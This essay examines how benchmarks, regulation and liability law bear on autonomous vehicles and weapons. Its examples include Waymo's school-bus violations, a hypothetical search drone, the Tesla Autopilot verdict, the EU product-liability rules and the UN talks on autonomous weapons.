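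Tests with real buses did not end the violations either. An article in public testimony to the Oregon Legislature describes a four-hour trial in a parking lot, for which Waymo brought two cars and a local official provided seven buses of different makes. The official said that "another two or three violations" followed. Such a trial can confirm that a car recognises a bus, but it can't include many of the traffic situations in which the car might move off.

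Austin's school district had asked Waymo for a simpler safeguard, staying off the roads while school buses were running, but Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company considered its software fixes sufficient. The refusal seems inconsistent with the restrictions Waymo accepted over floods and construction zones. Perhaps Waymo saw less danger because no bus incident had led to a collision, or perhaps stopping twice every school day would have cost too much. Pausing during those hours would still have been a sensible precaution until several weeks of driving had confirmed the fix.

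Both federal inquiries appear to be still open as of November 2026. A recall query can lead to a wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but few school buses run in summer, which was part of that period. Citations also depend on someone noticing the violation, and the first known case did not lead to one.

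### What the crash figures leave out

*Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that when Waymo announced the recall, it also said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Both announcements can be true, because none of the bus incidents in the recall report caused a collision, so none of them added to Waymo's crash rate. The cars could have passed many more stopped buses without changing that rate, as long as no child stepped into their path.

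Counting violations per mile would not have helped much, because most miles involved no stopped school bus. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA, so 12 citations over about seven weeks comes to fewer than one per million miles. The useful figure is the share of stopped buses that the cars passed illegally. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, but not how many of those have their stop arms out. The 12 citations would amount to about one in 290 stopped buses if the cars met 500 a week, or one in 29 if they met 50.

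The company knows the difference between overall safety figures and evidence about behaviour in single events. Favarò and colleagues say that a developer needs both, and their criterion for road rules mentions success rates per encounter. But passengers and city councils mostly see the crash comparison. A regulator could require companies to publish rates per encounter for a few rules, such as stopping for school buses, red lights and people on crossings.

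### Where the pass mark comes from

A rate of one in 290 can be judged only against a pass mark, which developers often take from human drivers. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall. Human drivers set a poor example here, since five of the six vehicles that the NTSB counted passing the bus on 12 January had people at the wheel. In its statement to CBS News, Waymo noted that Austin had once recorded more than 10,000 human violations around school buses a year, and said it was confident that its own cars did better.

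Waymo's two dozen violations can't be compared directly with human drivers' 10,000, because there are far more human drivers. If Waymo's cars made up 0.2% of the traffic around Austin's buses, human drivers in their place would have committed about 20 violations a year. Whether Waymo did better or worse depends on its share of the traffic, which can't be worked out from the two totals.

The result also depends on which human driver the system is compared with. An average driver is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone, so for some tests Waymo compares its software with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and watching the road. The company made such a comparison after one of its cars hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The girl had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Blad reports that Waymo said its car braked from about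 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

That may well be true, but it concerns only the moments after the girl appeared. A careful driver who saw a school, other children and a double-parked car might already have slowed to 10 mph. A benchmark that starts the human model "in the same situation" as the car also starts it at the speed the car had chosen. NHTSA's investigation covers those earlier choices, since it is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time.

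It is sensible to judge a self-driving car's crash record against that of human drivers. No car can avoid every collision, and if the alternative is a worse driver, delaying the better one means more deaths. The argument is weaker for a clear rule that a car can nearly always obey, such as staying stopped until a bus turns off its signals. Once the car has recognised the bus, obeying the rule requires no fine judgement, and one software error repeats across the whole fleet. A regulator could therefore accept "safer than an attentive human" for injuries and still set a target close to zero for violations of rules like this one.

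Regulators can also specify the situations in which a crash is unacceptable. The first binding United Nations regulation on automated driving, No. 157, dates from 2020 and covers cars that keep their lane by themselves. It forbids the system to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and it gives a formula for one common case. If a slower car cuts in after moving sideways in plain view for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid hitting it whenever

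time to collision > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds to react and assumes braking at 6 m/s². At a difference of 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 11.8 m. A manufacturer can test against this without knowing how often people crash. But the rule covers only the situation it was written for, and a regulation would need many such formulas to cover a city street.

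### Permission to field a weapon

Weapons have no equivalent of crashes per million miles, because nobody has comparable records of how often soldiers misidentify people. US policy has relied on senior officials instead. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 set no numerical pass mark, but required these officials to approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. For the second approval, they had to verify, among other things, that commanders and operators could exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, that realistic testing supported the weapon's reliability, and that lawyers had reviewed the weapon.

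That policy is now unsettled because the January 2026 memo reportedly dropped the requirement for human judgement and because of the Pentagon's wider revision. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed want to put similar reviews into law, where a memo could not remove them. Their June 2026 Senate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would make the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering mainly responsible for both reviews, but as a draft it has no legal force.

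Before fielding, the under secretary would have to verify that:

- the weapon, its controls and its operators' training allow appropriate human judgement and lawful use;
- engineers have built in protection against failures, tampering and cyberattack;
- lawyers have updated their review;
- someone is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data or use that could make the weapon fail.

A benchmark such as REBAR could supply evidence for the first and last points. For the search drone, the statement of limits would be more informative to the under secretary than an ARL, because lawful use depends on where the commander sends the drone. The draft doesn't specify how good the evidence must be. At the earlier review, test plans must meet "a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". This lets the standard rise with the danger, but two officials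 could reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

Each verification would last three years and extend to any "substantially similar variant". Waymo's software update of August 2025 shows the risk in that phrase. One of its changes, to how the cars predicted what others would do, led some of them to drive past stopped school buses. The draft partly addresses this risk by separately requiring tests of later changes to confirm that critical safety features still work, but someone would still have to recognise that a change to prediction affects safety.

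The exceptions are broad. One covers unarmed platforms, even autonomous ones, and could exempt a drone like REBAR's if it only finds targets for others to attack. The drone's targeting software might still need review as an "artificial intelligence capability", a separate category in the draft. The under secretary could also temporarily waive the updated legal review during a conflict, when a faulty weapon would probably do the most damage.

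Another exception resembles the comparison with human drivers. The Secretary of Defense could exempt a weapon that no operator continuously monitors if a review showed it to be safer and more reliable for its intended use than approved weapons under constant supervision. Congress's defence committees would have 30 days to object. A good benchmark would matter greatly here, because "safer" could rest on a comparison of scores. If one weapon misidentified fewer vehicles and the other showed more restraint near civilians, an average could favour either, depending on how the two results were weighted.

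### Labels and training for users

Most users will never read a readiness review. For them, VDE SPEC 90012, the German specification based on the VCIO model, provides a label that grades each value separately from A to G, much like the energy label on a fridge. Buyers can take in this profile at a glance, and it avoids averaging privacy with reliability. But an energy label works because a fridge does much the same job in every kitchen. A drone with a B for reliability may be excellent over empty desert and unfit for use over a village, and a single letter can't show that difference.

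West Point, the US Army's academy, is trying to train the commander as well. Its instructors are testing training software called TEELAWS in a philosophy course, according to DVIDS (2026), the US military's media service. Perceptronics Solutions developed the software with the academy. Cadets work through tactical problems and decide which parts of a mission, such as an ambush, to give to an autonomous weapon and which to give to people. The software then gives each course of action an "ethical score", which represents its model's confidence that the action complies with the law of armed conflict. Unlike a REBAR score, this score applies to a person's plan for using the weapon rather than to the machine.

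The model is Bayesian, meaning it revises probabilities as evidence comes in. Suppose a cadet thinks there is a 70% chance that a house is empty, and then a drone sees nobody inside. If the drone detects occupants 80% of the time and never reports people who aren't there, the chance that the house is empty rises to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 92%. If it detects occupants only 40% of the time, the chance rises to about 80%.

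A cadet who sees only "92%" may treat it as permission, although there is still about one chance in 12 that people are inside. The cadet learns more from comparing 92% with 80%, which shows how much the score depends on how well the drone sees. TEELAWS identifies the facts that most affect the score and uses them to coach the cadet. This is probably the most valuable part of the software, since real commanders won't have a score for every house but can learn to ask how well the drone sees.

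Maj. Grace Ryan, who advises the cadets on the project, told DVIDS that the coaching had helped her classes discuss legal and ethical considerations. That is a reasonable early sign, but better discussion may not lead to better decisions. Labels may not either, because they could make people trust a system more whether or not the trust is warranted.

Researchers could test both by giving officers ten proposed missions for the search drone, five of them in places where civilians are likely. One group would see a readiness level and success rate, another the statement of limits, and a third only the drone's specifications. The researchers would count how many of the five dangerous missions and how many of the five suitable ones each group rejected. Both counts matter because officers who rejected all ten missions after reading a warning would have learned only to distrust the drone.

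## Do benchmarks help to assign responsibility for harm?

A commander who has read the search drone's limits and still sends it into a town has fewer excuses than one who was never given them. Suppose an army links the drone to a missile battery that fires at whatever the drone marks. The army's file on the drone includes its REBAR results, which show a low success rate near bystanders. On a market day, the commander sends the drone into a town to look for a radar truck. The drone marks the truck, and the missile kills a woman at a nearby fruit stall. Her family wants compensation, a prosecutor is considering charges, and a military inquiry is examining what went wrong.

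### What they have to show

The family, the prosecutor and the inquiry work under different rules, but most of what they need falls under four headings.

| They must show | What a benchmark can supply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A standard | A written requirement, such as holding back near bystanders, with a pass mark | Whether the law imposes that requirement |
| A breach | The drone's record in tests | What the drone and the people did on this mission |
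| Knowledge | A dated report of the fault, and a list of who received it | Whether the commander read and understood it |
| Causation | How often the drone fails in such situations | Whether another choice would have saved this woman |

Benchmark results are strongest as evidence of what people knew before they used a system. If a test report described the fault that later caused harm, the developer and the commander would have to explain why they went ahead, and could not simply say that nobody foresaw the problem. An overall readiness level would not have this effect because it does not describe the fault.

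Causation is harder because a failure rate describes many missions and the family is suing over one. A claimant could compare the drone with the alternative that the commander should have used:

share of harm due to the choice = (p − q)/p

Here p is the drone's failure rate and q is the alternative's. If the drone fails to hold back in 80% of such cases and human observers would have failed in 10%, the share is 70/80, or 87.5%. Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, so that figure would help the family. If the observers would have failed in 50% of cases, the share falls to 37.5%. The formula assumes that the observers would fail only where the drone also fails. A bigger problem is that q is usually unknown. REBAR's trial did not test human observers, so the family would have p but not q. Courts are also reluctant to decide a case on statistics alone.

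The drone's log of the mission could be better evidence. Diller and colleagues designed their logs so that an auditor can reconstruct when and why the software made each decision. If the log shows that the drone detected the woman and marked the truck anyway, the fault lies in its decision rules. If the log doesn't show her, the camera software probably missed her. But the log records only how the software interpreted the camera images, so the army would need to keep the images too.

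### Negligence and industry standards

A civilian case shows the ordinary rules more clearly, because lawsuits over missiles face special obstacles. Suppose a towing company uses the same software in a drone that descends beside stolen cars to photograph their number plates. The drone has the same poor record near bystanders, and one of its rotors injures a boy on the pavement.

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) defines negligence as behaviour that falls short of the care a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances. A benchmark is evidence of what careful people do, but courts can reject it, and it sets the required level of care only if a court or legislature adopts it. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost after their tugs, which had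 no working radios, missed a storm warning. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A company sued over harm caused by its drone therefore couldn't win simply by showing that the drone had passed the industry's usual test.

Failing a voluntary test doesn't prove negligence either, since the test might cover conditions that the drone never meets. Breaking a mandatory safety rule is more serious, and many American courts treat an unexcused breach as negligence in itself.

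Learned Hand, the judge in the tug case, later proposed a formula under which a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose each landing has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an injury that costs $50,000. The expected loss is $50 per landing, so under this formula a company that refuses to pay $20 for someone to keep people clear is negligent. Judges rarely do this calculation literally, partly because they seldom know the probability. A benchmark could estimate it if its simulator is realistic enough.

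The boy could also sue the developer over the product's design. In many American states, he would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A benchmark could be very useful here, because an expert could give the drone a rule against landing near people and run the same tests again. If the success rate near bystanders rose from 20% to 90% and the drone still found nearly all the cars, the developer would struggle to justify leaving the rule out.

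American product law also gives more weight to failing a safety standard than to meeting one. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of that law, a product that doesn't comply with a safety statute is defective with respect to the risks the statute addresses. A jury may consider compliance, but it doesn't rule out a defect.

The tester's liability depends on what it told people. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger injured in a crash. Three years earlier, the House of Lords had held that a surveyor who let a damaged ship, the *Nicholas H*, sail owed no such duty to the owners of the lost cargo. The boy was injured, so his claim is more like the passenger's. A tester who carelessly passed the drone could therefore be liable to him in England, but one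 who published the low score gave the right warning.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the boy would have to prove that the drone was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so two identical drones sold a few weeks apart could fall under different laws.

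Software counts as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the instructions, any recall, the product's ability to keep learning, and its reasonably foreseeable use. A "do not land near people" label on a drone would help the developer, but less so if the developer sold the drone to companies that work in busy streets.

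The disclosure rules could bring benchmark results into court. Once the boy has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence consists of logs from thousands of simulated flights.

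The court must presume that the drone was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered;
- the drone breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the boy shows that they are likely. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

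A low REBAR score would not trigger the presumption about mandatory requirements, because no law requires a drone to pass REBAR. It could still help to show that a defect was likely. If a legislature made a minimum score compulsory, a score below it could trigger the presumption, so the choice of minimum would matter a great deal.

A good score offers the developer less protection. In the European Union, compliance with the law is a defence only when the legal requirement itself caused the defect. Another defence applies if the objective state of scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. A public benchmark that reveals the defect would undermine it. Because the standard is objective, a developer can't improve its position by declining to run the test.

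The towing company's recklessness would not reduce what the developer owes the boy, since the directive rules out reductions for the acts of third parties. The developer might recover some of the money from the company under national law. The tester is not among the businesses the directive makes liable, unless it also supplied part of the product. A company that substantially modified the drone outside the developer's control and then put it into service would itself count as a manufacturer.

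The directive entitles people to compensation for injury and for certain damage to property and data. It does not cover illegal behaviour that harms nobody, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

### Benavides v. Tesla

American juries can divide blame between a user and a developer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. According to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese account of a report by the news site Electrek, Tesla owed about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

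In November 2026, Tesla was still asking a federal appeals court to overturn the verdict, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). Tesla blames the driver's recklessness and denies that the car had a defect. The victims' side replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that there were defects and that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety, according to *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to about $129 million, three times the compensation.

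Autopilot needs a driver's supervision, so the car was not fully autonomous. The case is still relevant to benchmarks because it depended partly on what the driver believed. A company that advertises a high readiness score and leaves out the test conditions could face the same accusation. The case also shows why logs need protection. The Washington Post reported after the trial that Tesla had said it could not find key data from the crash, and that an expert for the plaintiffs had recovered the data from the car's computer.

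Groups disagree about the effect of such verdicts. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce argue that the $243 million Tesla verdict could stifle innovation (Kang 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answers that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both effects are plausible, and which one is stronger probably depends on whether a company that looks for faults and repairs them pays less than one that doesn't look.

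### Who answers for a driverless car?

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not ticket anyone because it had no driver. Under Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect in July 2026, California police can give the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice also goes to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the manufacturer's permits and can restrict or suspend them.

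The law sets no fine for a notice. A fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to Waymo anyway, whereas a restriction on its permit could keep cars off the road. The notices could also help to check benchmarks. If a company's software almost never made illegal turns in simulation but its cars kept receiving notices for them, the department would have good reason to question the simulator.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further and sets out in advance who is responsible. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives itself. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", whom prosecutors can't charge over how the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. The user must still take over when the car issues a proper request. If nobody on board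 has that role, a licensed operator takes on duties such as monitoring the journey.

The Act requires an authorised vehicle to drive both safely and legally, and defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A compliance benchmark measures something close to this risk. A regulator could estimate how often a car runs red lights, for example, and set a maximum rate. The Act gives no number for "acceptably low".

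The Act also requires the government to write safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as those driven by "careful and competent" humans. That standard is higher than the safety of the average driver, but engineers would still have to express it in figures.

When an authorised car breaks traffic law, the regulator can order the company to correct the problem, impose a financial penalty or, in serious cases, withdraw the authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold what it must disclose, with heavier penalties in some cases where someone dies or is seriously injured. A company that hid a bad benchmark result could therefore face more serious consequences than one that reported it.

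Compensation is handled separately under an earlier British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer pays people injured by a car that was driving itself, so they do not need to understand the software to be compensated. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the Department for Transport announced that companies could run small pilots of taxi- and bus-like services from spring 2026, and that it would put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

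A good average safety record does not determine who is responsible for a particular crash. Koopman and Widen imagine driverless cars that cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, with every remaining death caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. Each victim's family would still have a strong case, because a careful driver would have stopped. Koopman and Widen also warn about what they call a risk subsidy. A car may have a better record than older cars because of its automatic emergency brakes, even though switching on the self-driving software makes it more dangerous. They cite an analysis in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off. A lawyer trying to show that the software caused harm should therefore compare the same kind of car with the software on and off.

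### The commander and the state

In the case of the missile, the woman's death doesn't by itself prove that anyone committed a crime, because the law of armed conflict doesn't prohibit all harm to civilians. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm that is clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The prosecutor generally has to show that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would happen in the ordinary course of events.

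The score would help to prove what the commander knew, but it might not prove enough. Say half of the targets in the town have a bystander nearby and the drone wrongly marks 80% of those, so the chance of a wrong mark is 40% for each target. If the drone finds ten targets, the chance of at least one wrong mark is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 99.4%. A prosecutor would argue that the commander was almost certain to endanger somebody by sending the drone. The defence would reply that a wrong mark was unlikely for any one target, at 40%. Both arguments fit the numbers, so the court would have to decide whether to consider the mission or the single attack. It would also have to weigh the value of the radar truck, which REBAR does not measure.

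In law, "command responsibility" is narrower than the phrase suggests and covers commanders who failed to act when they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes. A drone is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime, so the doctrine is a poor fit for the officer who launched it. It might apply to a general who knew that officers were criminally ignoring the drone's limits and did nothing.

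The state is easier to hold responsible, at least in law. The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when they choose their weapons. If a drone with an operator was available, the low score would make it hard to claim that the army had taken those precautions. A state bound by this rule is responsible for breaches by its armed forces even if no court convicts anyone. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, UN experts confirmed in 2022 that the state is responsible for wrongful acts involving autonomous weapons. In practice, the woman's family may have no court in which to sue a foreign state and may have to rely on voluntary payments.

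The developer may also avoid liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which concerned a helicopter crash, the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over design defects. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers it knew about and the government did not.

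If this developer met the first two conditions, handing over the REBAR report would probably satisfy the third. The same report that exposes the commander could then protect the company that built the drone. Worse, a developer that never tested the drone near bystanders might have no known danger to report. The European rule for civilian products is better on this point because it depends on what was discoverable, not on what the company chose to find out.

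### Does autonomy leave a gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. The programmers could not be blamed for choices they could not predict, particularly if they had warned users about this, and the commander could not be blamed for choices he or she did not control. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it could not suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can answer for deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

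The search drone does not create this gap, because the army had a written warning that it would often endanger someone, even though nobody could predict which bystander. A commander who sends it into a town is like a person who fires an inaccurate gun towards a crowd. Testing makes a weapon's failures more predictable, and the more predictable they are, the weaker Sparrow's argument is.

His argument is stronger for a drone with an excellent record. Suppose it held back correctly in 3,000 varied tests, the commander followed every limit, and it still killed the woman because of a combination of shadows and stall awnings that nobody had tested. Perhaps nobody was careless. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied that the important question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. People accept that nobody may be to blame when a well-built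 bridge collapses, as long as its engineers kept the risk low enough. On this view, a benchmark could help regulators decide whether a drone exposes civilians to less risk than the alternatives do.

The comparison with bridges is imperfect because people who cross a bridge usually benefit from it and can vote for the officials who regulate it, whereas the woman at the fruit stall had no say in the acceptable failure rate for an enemy's drone. It is therefore more important that the state at least owe compensation and an explanation, which it can provide without finding a culprit.

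Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. A log can't make up for a lack of control. If the missile fires half a second after the drone marks a target, an inquiry can reconstruct the decision perfectly, but nobody would have had time to intervene.

### The UN talks of November 2026

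Governments disagree about whether a legal gap exists. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Russia and the United States consider existing law sufficient, while others want new rules because the law of war binds states and people but not machines. The two camps share some ground in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by a UN group of government experts, which states that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine at any stage of a weapon's life. It also lists testing, including realistic simulations, as a way to ensure that people understand a weapon's likely effects. A benchmark like REBAR could contribute to that understanding.

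The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair said it covers human control and judgement, risk reduction, and responsibility and accountability, according to a transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In August the Red Cross had praised an earlier version in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had forced the removal of important paragraphs at the last minute. Turkey stated for the record that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

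A conference in Geneva then responded to the report on 21 November by giving the experts two more years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports. The conference works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed immediate negotiations without success, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

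For now, the woman's family would have to rely on the law that existed before the talks. The experts could still make the next text more useful to such families, for instance by requiring states to keep test results and mission logs. They are much less likely to agree on a readiness score, which would probably be premature.

### Can a score become a shield?

In their abstract, Diller and colleagues write that benchmarks can help to hold accountable "those who misuse" autonomous systems. That phrase fits the commander, but it leaves out the developer who built a targeting drone with no apparent rule about bystanders and the official who bought the drone. Their version of the "responsible" principle even holds "users" responsible for a system's development, although other principles place duties on the organisations that design it.

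Blaming the user is often fair, but it also suits others who might share the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

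A benchmark could make this worse. A developer might attach a list of 30 limits to a drone, sell the drone to an army that fights mainly in towns, and point to the list after every death. A commander could likewise say that the drone had a certified level of 80 and that nobody could expect an officer to question that level. With REBAR's arithmetic, the level might even be high because the drone had failed the easier tests.

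Legislators can make regulatory approval protect a manufacturer from liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred most claims under state law by a patient whose catheter had burst. Under American car-safety law, by contrast, meeting a federal standard does not exempt a manufacturer from ordinary liability. The car rule suits current compliance benchmarks much better, because nobody has yet shown that a high score predicts good behaviour once a system is deployed.

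Developers can also reasonably complain that benchmark results may be used against them unfairly. REBAR's trial had 43 key attributes and 12 levels of difficulty, which could give 516 separate results. If 5% of them fell below the pass mark by chance, a lawyer could pick one of about 26 bad results after an accident and claim that it was a warning. The more a company tests, the more of these results it produces. Developers and buyers can reduce this problem by agreeing on the important results and their pass marks before testing starts, and by recording how they dealt with each failure.

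Benchmarks could also record who made each decision. For the search drone, the developer would sign for leaving out the bystander rule, the tester for the test method, the buying official for accepting the drone with that fault, and the commander for choosing the town. The file would then name all four people, not only the commander, and an inquiry could ask each of them for reasons.

The law could protect companies that look for faults while still requiring them to fully compensate the people they injure. For example, a legislature could rule out punitive damages for a developer that published a bad result promptly, warned every user and repaired the fault as fast as it reasonably could. A developer that hid the result, or kept selling the drone for use in towns, would not get this protection.
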